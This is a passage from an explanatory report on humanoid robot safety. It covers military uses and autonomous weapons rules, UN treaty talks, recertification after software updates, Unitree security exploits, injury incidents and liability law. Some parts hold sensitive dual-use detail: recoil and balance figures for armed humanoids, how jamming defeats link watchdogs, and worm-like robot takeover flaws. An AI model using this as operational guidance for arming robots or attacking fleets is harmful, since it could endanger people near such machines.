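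The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an updated edition within 90 days, by early September, and annual reviews after that. No updated text appears to have been public by early December. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI, to be published "where appropriate". Nguyen and Horowitz observe that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command instead of with external regulators.

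A separate American standard, MIL-STD-882E, covers ordinary accidents. Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, and a higher rating requires a more senior official to accept the remaining risk. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a high risk must go to a senior acquisition executive.

Unlike factory rules, this system lets a commander compare the risk of using a robot with the risk of doing the job without it. Suppose carrying supplies to a forward position takes an hour and kills a soldier once in 500 trips, while a robot doing the same job seriously injures someone once in 5,000 trips. The robot's hourly rate would be 200 times the PL d limit, but using it would still be much safer. The commander should also consider who bears the new risk, because the robot may protect the soldier who used to carry the load but endanger a wounded soldier lying on the path.

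### Carrying loads, firing by remote control and choosing targets

The same robot needs different operating modes for carrying a load, firing on an operator's command and choosing targets itself. The table gives examples of suitable rules, and its last row reflects American practice.

| | Unarmed support | Remotely operated weapon | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical job | Carrying supplies, inspecting a suspected bomb | Guarding a position under an operator's control | Attacking a type of target within a set area |
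| Modes | Travel, inspection, loading, maintenance | Travel with the weapon locked, aiming, firing, unloaded maintenance | The same, plus an attack mode with limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks |
| Human authorisation | A commander approves the task and route | An operator approves each target and fires | A commander approves the mission and its limits; nobody approves each target |
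| Fallback if the link fails | Continue to cover, lie down or return, as planned | Lock the weapon at once; move the body as planned | End the attack, or continue only within limits approved beforehand |
| Review | System safety and testing; legal review if it helps direct attacks | Legal review and testing | Legal review, testing and usually senior review |

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, called for similar limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It also said that a weapon should not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and that people should be able to deactivate it in time or it should deactivate itself. Delegations changed the draft before adopting a final version in September 2026.

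Simple software can enforce some of these limits with a timer, a counter and a satellite-positioning boundary, although an enemy can interfere with satellite signals. The draft's further restriction to "military objects" is much harder to enforce, because the robot has to recognise what it is looking at.

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also unclear. The American definition allows a semi-autonomous weapon to engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a particular tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original approval allows the swarm to hunt for the individual tanks.

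The same article describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator decides whether to attack. If only a software setting or a rule for operators keeps a weapon semi-autonomous, testers need to try to change its mode without authorization, just as they would try to trigger a forbidden mode change in a home robot.

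Humanoids raise a further problem because they may be able to use a soldier's rifle without modification. The expert group's draft defined an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. A robot that picks up a rifle might not fit that description until it starts shooting. A cautious reviewer would treat any humanoid as armed if its software enables it to aim a gun and pull the trigger.

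### Stopping under fire

A warehouse humanoid that stands still after a fault is usually in little danger, but in combat it is a person-sized target and may block a trench, reveal a position or be captured with its data. The White House memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A military robot may have to keep working outside those conditions, where a home robot could sit down.

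Safety functions can also give the enemy a way to stop the robot. A watchdog like the one in the Siemens cell, which stops the robot when messages cease, would let a jammer stop every such robot within range. Without the watchdog, nobody could stop a jammed robot remotely, so designers need an onboard fallback that works without a link.

*Lying down and cutting power* makes the robot a smaller target but strands its load, which is unacceptable if that is a wounded soldier. *Walking on to cover* keeps the load moving, but the robot must navigate alone and detect anyone lying in its path. *Returning to base* may lead the enemy to the people who sent it. None of these is always safest, so the commander has to choose a fallback for each stage of a mission, and testers have to test every option the robot offers.

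Armed robots need separate safe states for the body and the weapon. The firing mechanism, unlike the legs, can be fail-passive, because an electrical trigger cannot fire without power. A sensible design would therefore lock the weapon as soon as the link fails but keep the balance controller running.

Firing a weapon can make the robot fall. A common 5.56 mm rifle recoils with an impulse of about 5 to 6 newton-seconds per shot. In the simplified balance model, an average humanoid with 10 cm of foot behind its centre of mass can absorb about 23 newton-seconds without stepping, so a quick burst of four or five shots would use up its margin. If the robot fell while firing, the remaining shots could go in any direction. The weapon lock therefore has to engage when the robot loses balance as well as when it loses communication.

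### Humanoids and legged robots in armed forces

Foundation, a San Francisco company, openly markets its humanoid Phantom for military work. It says it sent two Phantoms to Ukraine for trials in early 2026 and has American military research contracts worth $24 million. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, argues that humanoids could take over dangerous jobs from soldiers. No independent results from the Ukrainian trials appear to be public. A trial of two robots can show whether mud, cold and radio interference stop them from working, but even if they ran for 200 hours without a dangerous fall, the true rate could still be one every 67 hours.

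Armies have more experience with four-legged robots than with humanoids. The US Air Force has used Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 to patrol a base, and in 2024 the US Army tested an armed version in Saudi Arabia. That year, Chinese state television showed a four-legged robot carrying a rifle during an exercise in Cambodia, and a British company, Brit Alliance, demonstrated unarmed reconnaissance models to Ukrainian soldiers. These examples show that a four-legged robot can carry a camera or a gun, but the public accounts give no failure rates. To move supplies, Ukrainian forces rely mainly on wheeled and tracked robots, which do not have to balance.

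Most public evidence about weapons that select their own targets comes from flying weapons, and that evidence is disputed. Just Security reports that Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U as an autonomous munition, reportedly able to find and attack targets without an operator. A 2021 UN report raised the possibility that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had done so in Libya, but its maker, STM, disputes that it acted autonomously. The Just Security article found no reports of American forces deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon has not directly denied deploying them.

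### Why the evidence is weaker

*The enemy changes the conditions.* If a robot tells soldiers from civilians in 3,000 test encounters without a mistake, its error rate in similar encounters is probably below 0.1%. But if the enemy finds a disguise that fools the robot half the time and uses it in 2% of encounters, the error rate rises to at least 1%, ten times that bound. Testers can have a skilled team try to deceive the robot, but they can only measure how it handles the tricks that the team thinks of.

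The share of civilians matters even if nobody tries to deceive the robot. Take a detector that classifies both fighters and civilians correctly 99% of the time:

| People present | Fighters identified | Civilians mistaken for fighters | Civilians among those identified as fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 fighters, 50 civilians | 49.5 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 5 fighters, 95 civilians | 4.95 | 0.95 | 16% |
| 1 fighter, 99 civilians | 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% |

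A legal review based on a test with equal numbers of fighters and civilians would therefore be badly misleading for a crowded town. The robot would also have to recognise fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, because the law protects them even though they are still in uniform.

*Lost links and lost robots hide failures.* If 100 robots go out and 60 return with clean records, anywhere from zero to 40% could have malfunctioned. Jamming makes this worse because it can stop a robot from sending its records before the robot is destroyed. The robots that return probably also had easier missions.

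*Results are secret.* Armies have good reason to hide their robots' weaknesses from the enemy. But secrecy prevents outside experts from finding mistakes in the tests, and other armies from learning about them. An independent testing office with access to classified results can help. The Pentagon has one, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025. Armies could also publish their test methods, the number of trials and the kinds of countermeasure tested, without revealing which ones worked.

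### The makers' pledge

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged not to arm their general-purpose mobile robots or help others to do so. They promised to review customers' plans where possible and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They also said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence. An unarmed robot that carries supplies for an army therefore appears compatible with the pledge.

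The signatories argued that arming widely available robots would make the public trust the robots less. Employees and customers can hold the companies to their promise, but no outside body enforces it. A buyer can mount a gun on a robot without telling the maker. Foundation and Ghost Robotics are not among the six signatories, and armies that want armed robots can buy from companies that did not sign.

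The White House memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on for a mission. A maker that enforces a ban on weapons with a remote lock might therefore have to remove the lock from robots it sells to the US military, or give up the sale.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states make decisions by consensus. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol in 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

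The UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also want binding rules that would ban weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns that users "likely will not know" who or what an autonomous weapon will strike. Under such a ban, an armed humanoid could not choose human targets itself, however well it performed in tests, but a remotely operated one could remain lawful.

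Russia considers existing law sufficient to govern autonomous weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and argued that these weapons could reduce harm. Russia accepts that humans must control them but wants each state to decide how. The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions.

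Relying on existing law instead of a ban is a reasonable position, because a machine does not panic or take revenge, and a ban could exclude a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. But outsiders cannot check whether such a weapon exists if review results are secret. Relying on existing law also means trusting each state to review its own weapons honestly, and to reject one it badly wants. A treaty would set a common limit but would be hard to enforce, because an inspector may be unable to tell from the hardware whether a robot needs human permission to fire.

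On 4 September the expert group adopted a report by consensus. It covers what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, human judgement and control, testing and other measures to reduce risk, and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations, even where it uses the word "must". Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

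The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, because major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked it. The states instead asked the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and will decide whether it is binding after the drafting is finished. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. A defence ministry that wants to field an armed robot before the end of 2028 will therefore probably still judge it by its own policy and its lawyers' reading of existing law.

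## Keeping approval valid after updates, security flaws and accidents

Whoever approves a robot, whether a defence ministry or a notified body, examines the software it runs at the time. A conveyor may run the same program for 20 years, so its certificate stays accurate as long as someone maintains the machine. Software determines how a humanoid balances, what it recognises and how hard it grips, so each update can change its behaviour in ways that affect safety. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a notified body's certificate for a design lasts at most five years. A robot updated monthly would go through 60 versions in that time.

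Assessing every version from scratch would be slow and would discourage makers from fixing dangerous bugs quickly. But a certificate that covered anything the maker later installed would be worthless. So somebody has to work out which evidence still holds after each update.

### Deciding what an update affects

No published standard explains how to do this for humanoids. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

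1. List what changed, and everything that shares a computer, sensor, loudspeaker or data source with it.
2. Mark each safety function whose inputs, code, timing or workload could differ, and each operating mode that uses the changed part.
3. Sort the existing evidence into results that still hold and results now in doubt.
4. Repeat the doubtful tests in the affected modes, plus a few stop tests in every mode in case the list missed something.
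5. Go back to the outside body if the update changes a safety function, adds a hazard, loosens a mode's limits or goes beyond what the certificate covers.
6. Release the update to a few robots first, keep the old version ready, and record which robot runs which version.

The table applies these steps to two updates for the imaginary 30 kg home humanoid.

| | New voice | New grasping policy |
|---|---|---|
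| What changes | How the robot sounds, but not what it understands or does | How the arms and hands reach, grip and let go |
| Safety functions to check | Spoken warnings; person detection, if it shares a computer with the voice | Hand speed and force limits, safe stop, balance with a load |
| Modes affected | Every mode in which the robot speaks | Working alone, sharing a room, handing over; remote operation if the policy assists the operator |
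| Evidence that still holds | Walking, gripping and contact-force tests | Motor and brake tests, walking without a load, docked mode |
| Tests to repeat | Whether people with poor hearing understand the warnings; detection time with the voice running | Contact forces, release at a 10 N pull, stops at many points in a grasp, harmful instructions |
| Outside body | Normally not needed | Needed if the policy affects a safety function or brings new objects, heavier loads or looser limits |

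The new voice should be nearly harmless, but this can't be assumed. If it slows person detection by 50 milliseconds, someone walking toward the robot at 1.6 m/s gets 8 cm closer before it reacts. If the update also changes speech recognition, it affects the handover mode, which begins when an adult asks for something.

A new grasping policy can make the robot fall even if the balance controller is unchanged. If the new policy makes the robot hold a 5 kg load 20 cm further forward, the combined centre of mass of the robot and load moves forward by almost 3 cm. If the toes originally reached 10 cm ahead of the centre of mass, that shift uses up more than a quarter of the margin. The old stop tests don't cover this pose.

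Effects like this are easy to miss when parts are tested separately. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper with input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, gives a hospital example. An update makes one system's estimates of surgical risk more accurate, but an unchanged second system that uses those estimates to set its alarms may get worse. A robot's object detector and grasping policy depend on each other in a similar way.

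### When European law treats an update as a new machine

The Machinery Regulation uses the term *substantial modification* for a physical or digital change that meets all of these conditions:

- It happens after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It therefore requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

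A policy that lets the robot carry knives could qualify if the maker has to add a function that stops the robot when someone comes near the blade, but one that only picks up the same cups more neatly does not. The stability condition matters especially for bipeds, because a heavier load or a longer reach may require new protection against falls.

Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and must carry out a new conformity assessment. A warehouse operator that retrains its robots to lift heavier totes could become the robots' legal manufacturer. Private owners who modify a robot for their own use are exempt. When several firms modify a complex machine, each may be responsible for its own part. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* warns that separating their responsibilities can be difficult.

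The word "planned" is a weak point because a maker could argue that it plans every update it writes, so none is substantial. The AI Act avoids this problem because its test is whether the change was foreseen in the *initial* conformity assessment. As CERRE explains, the Commission's general guide to product rules similarly refers to the initial risk assessment. That reading is more sensible for machinery too, but the guide is not binding.

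An update may need a notified body's approval even if it is not substantial. A maker with a type-examination certificate must report every modification that may affect the machine's conformity, and the body must approve it as an addition to the certificate. Under the Commission's guide, the maker can reuse earlier tests for anything the change does not affect.

An amending law published in July exempts machinery from direct application of most of the AI Act's high-risk provisions, according to the law firm Cooley, and directs the Commission to add matching health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Makers will have to watch for those additions to find out what a learned safety function must do after an update.

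### Approving a robot in stages

*Dynamic certification* starts with a narrow approval and widens it as evidence comes in. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a city delivery robot. Engineers begin with formal models and simulation. They then test the robot in a controlled real environment, choosing situations where it is likely to fail, and finally in the city under close monitoring. A regulator can extend the approval to similar uses, or restrict or revoke it if performance drops or a new risk appears.

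The paper was republished as a book chapter in 2025, but it remains a framework, with no trial on a real robot and no guidance on how much evidence should justify each extension. Regulators have gone further with a more modest idea, the pre-approved change plan. The American medical regulator, the FDA, lets makers of AI-based devices describe changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. A plan for the home humanoid might allow retraining on new household objects of up to 2 kg, provided the speed limits stay the same and the robot completes 300 handovers without a failed release.

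| Approach | What the outside body approves | Who approves later changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type examination | One design | The outside body, if conformity may be affected | Slow for monthly updates |
| Quality assurance | The maker's design and testing process | Mostly the maker, under audit | Relies on the maker's judgement |
| Change plan | A design, a range of changes and their tests | The maker, within that range | Encourages a broad, vague plan |
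| Dynamic certification | A narrow operating domain | The regulator, as evidence grows | Needs a regulator with good data and enough staff |

CERRE points out that makers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, since a broader one covers more later updates. An assessor should therefore reject a plan that permits "improved manipulation" without limits on load, speed and objects.

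Continuous approval could also weaken the first check. An assessor who expects monitoring to catch problems may pass a doubtful robot. By the time a problem appears, thousands of customers may depend on the product, and withdrawing approval is harder than refusing it. Some hazards will come to light only when the robot injures someone. Bakirtzis and colleagues share part of this concern, calling "deploy and monitor" a recipe for repeated failures and warning that without better ways to predict and measure performance, their own scheme could become "a mere regulatory checklist".

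A single strict check is out of date within months, because by then no robot runs the software that was checked. Staged approval suits humanoids better, but only if the first approval is based entirely on evidence available that day, without counting future monitoring. After that, the maker should be free to tighten the robot's limits immediately but should need outside approval to loosen them.

### Security flaws as physical hazards

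An attacker who controls a humanoid can make it walk into someone or can disable the function that would have stopped it. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard, and requires machines to record changes to their software.

Reliability figures do not cover attacks, because they assume that robots fail independently. If 500 robots ran nonstop, each at the weak end of PL d, two of them would have a dangerous failure of the same safety function within the same hour about once every 900 years. But one attack could disable that function in all 500 on the same afternoon.

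The best-documented cases involve the Chinese maker Unitree, partly because researchers can afford its robots. On 20 September 2025 two researchers disclosed a flaw that let someone nearby take complete control of its G1 and H1 humanoids and two four-legged models. They said an infected robot could then infect others in range. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the researchers first contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped responding in July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced it had completed most of the fixes.

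In February 2026 an entry in the American government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), reported that an unauthorised person could alter Unitree's software updates and the robots would still accept them as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect the company's whole range at the time. A version number is therefore poor evidence that an affected robot is running the software the assessor approved.

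In August the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed another way to take over a G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's warning that an attacker could disable collision detection on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). Laflamme showed that the attack could spread from one robot to another, but had only two to test it on. Unitree responded better this time, fixing the part of the problem in its online service within about two months and paying Laflamme $5,000. The flaws in the robot itself were harder to fix, and The Hacker News could not confirm in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that any software release had fixed them.

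Since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

| Report | Actively exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker learns of it | 24 hours after the maker learns of it |
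| Full notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix is available | Within a month |

The reports go through a single online platform to a national cybersecurity team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act's technical requirements for products follow in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Makers do not have to report routine bugs or flaws they patch before anyone exploits them, as TechTarget notes. A maker would therefore not have to report a discovery like Laflamme's unless somebody used it in an attack. The cybersecurity team is not a machine safety authority, so a maker whose robots have become dangerous will have to inform the machinery regulators separately.

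Makers need to install security patches before they can repeat every physical test. A recital of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 39*, says that a patch which lowers cybersecurity risk and leaves the product's purpose unchanged is not a substantial modification. Such a patch could still delay a stop signal. A careful maker would install it at once but confine the robot to its safest modes until the stop tests are finished.

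### Turning accidents into evidence

To learn from an accident, investigators need to know what the robot detected and why it moved. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, to store timestamped sensor data, internal states and decisions. A humanoid's recorder should also store the software version, the operating mode, any remote commands, and the position of each person the robot had detected. Joint data take up little space. Three four-byte readings from each of 29 joints, 200 times a second, come to about 6 GB a day. Video is a bigger problem, mainly because of privacy, so a home robot could overwrite it every minute unless there has been a fall, a hard contact or an emergency stop.

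The Machinery Regulation's narrower rules require machines to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. If a safety system has self-evolving behaviour, the machine must also record data on the system's safety decisions and keep the data for one year. Both records are "exclusively" for showing an authority that the machine conforms, so researchers studying accidents have no right to them.

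#### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Press reports describe at least four cases in which a humanoid hurt someone. All appear to have been minor or of unknown severity:

- *December 2025:* a Unitree G1 that was copying a person's movements kicked an engineer during a test, according to the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025).
- *By early February 2026:* a robot collided with an elderly spectator in Chengdu and injured them, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026).
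- *March 2026:* a dancing robot hit a child in the face in a shopping mall, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026).
- *June 2026:* a robot, probably a G1, kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial-arts show in Xinjiang. The AI Incident Database records that there were no clear barriers, and that the boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed.

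Other widely shared cases involved no reported injury from contact. A Unitree H1 lurched at a visitor to a festival in Tianjin in February 2025, and an XPeng robot fell over on stage in Shenzhen a year later. CBS News reported that a robot in Macau startled a woman in March 2026, and that she needed hospital treatment although it never touched her. In April, a robot unexpectedly hugged a student in Xi'an. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video of a robot hitting a wall and erupting in sparks, but the reported damage was to the robot.

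The Xinjiang case is the most useful for safety engineers. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". If so, better hardware would not have helped the boy. The organisers needed a barrier, or the robot needed a function that stopped the routine when a child came close.

#### Registers and crash reports

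No official public register of humanoid accidents appears to exist. The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database rely mainly on news reports, and the OECD's summaries are AI-generated. A private site, The Machine Record, has stricter rules for evidence. It requires two independent sources unless it has a document from a regulator or court, as in its entry *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. None of these registers can provide an accident rate, because nobody publishes how many hours humanoids spend near people. They also overrepresent public shows, where spectators are filming, and probably miss most accidents in factories and homes.

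EU governments must give the Commission data on machine accidents and serious close calls, but only every five years and only for certain categories of machine. A humanoid updated monthly could go through 60 versions between reports.

Regulators know far more about automated cars than about robots that work among people. In 2021 the American road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and began publishing the data. A 2025 revision gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes. The reports don't include the distance driven, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from them alone, but they can count crashes and compare their circumstances.

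An accident in October 2023 showed why such a reporting duty matters. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that Cruise had withheld information about the accident. Cruise recalled 950 cars through a software update, and NHTSA later fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reports. A similar rule for humanoids should require reports to state the software version, the operating mode, how many hours the fleet has spent in that mode, and the injury. It should also cover falls near people that hurt nobody.

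The EU's machinery regulation already requires a maker that has reason to believe its product breaks the rules to correct, withdraw or recall it immediately, and to inform the authorities if it endangers people. A robot's maker may be able to correct it with a software download. This is much faster than returning robots to a factory, but it does not reach robots that are offline, and the new software needs the same checks as any other update.

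### Who pays when an approved robot hurts someone

Approval does not transfer liability from the maker to the assessor. In 2017 the EU's highest court considered whether TÜV Rheinland, which had assessed a French manufacturer of defective breast implants, was liable to a patient. The court left the conditions for such liability to national law. A victim of a robot accident will usually have a clearer claim against the manufacturer than against the assessor.

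The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. Under the new directive, the victim must prove that the robot was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. The directive expressly covers software. As long as the maker controls the updates, it can be liable for a bad update or for failing to provide one needed for safety. If an attacker exploits a defect in the robot, the maker remains fully liable to the victim.

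Other parties may be liable instead of the maker or alongside it:

- *The importer,* if the maker is outside the EU.
- *A company that substantially modifies the robot* outside the original maker's control.
- *The supplier of a defective component,* such as a person detector.
- *The employer, owner or remote operator,* under national law, if their carelessness contributed. For example, an employer may have removed a barrier.

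A certificate is useful evidence for the maker but does not rule out a defect. If the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, the court must presume it was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. Humanoid makers face extra uncertainty because they have no harmonised standard to follow. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises machinery makers in that position to take account of the current state of science and technology in their risk assessments, and warns that they could otherwise be liable.

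The United States has no equivalent federal law, so claims depend mainly on state law. An injured worker can usually get compensation through the employer's insurance without proving fault. In return, the worker generally cannot sue the employer, but can still sue the robot's maker.

In Europe, a robot's records may decide an accident victim's case. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. But victims generally have three years to sue, while the Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data on a learning system's safety decisions for only one year. If a victim waits 18 months, the maker may have lawfully deleted the data that would have explained the accident.
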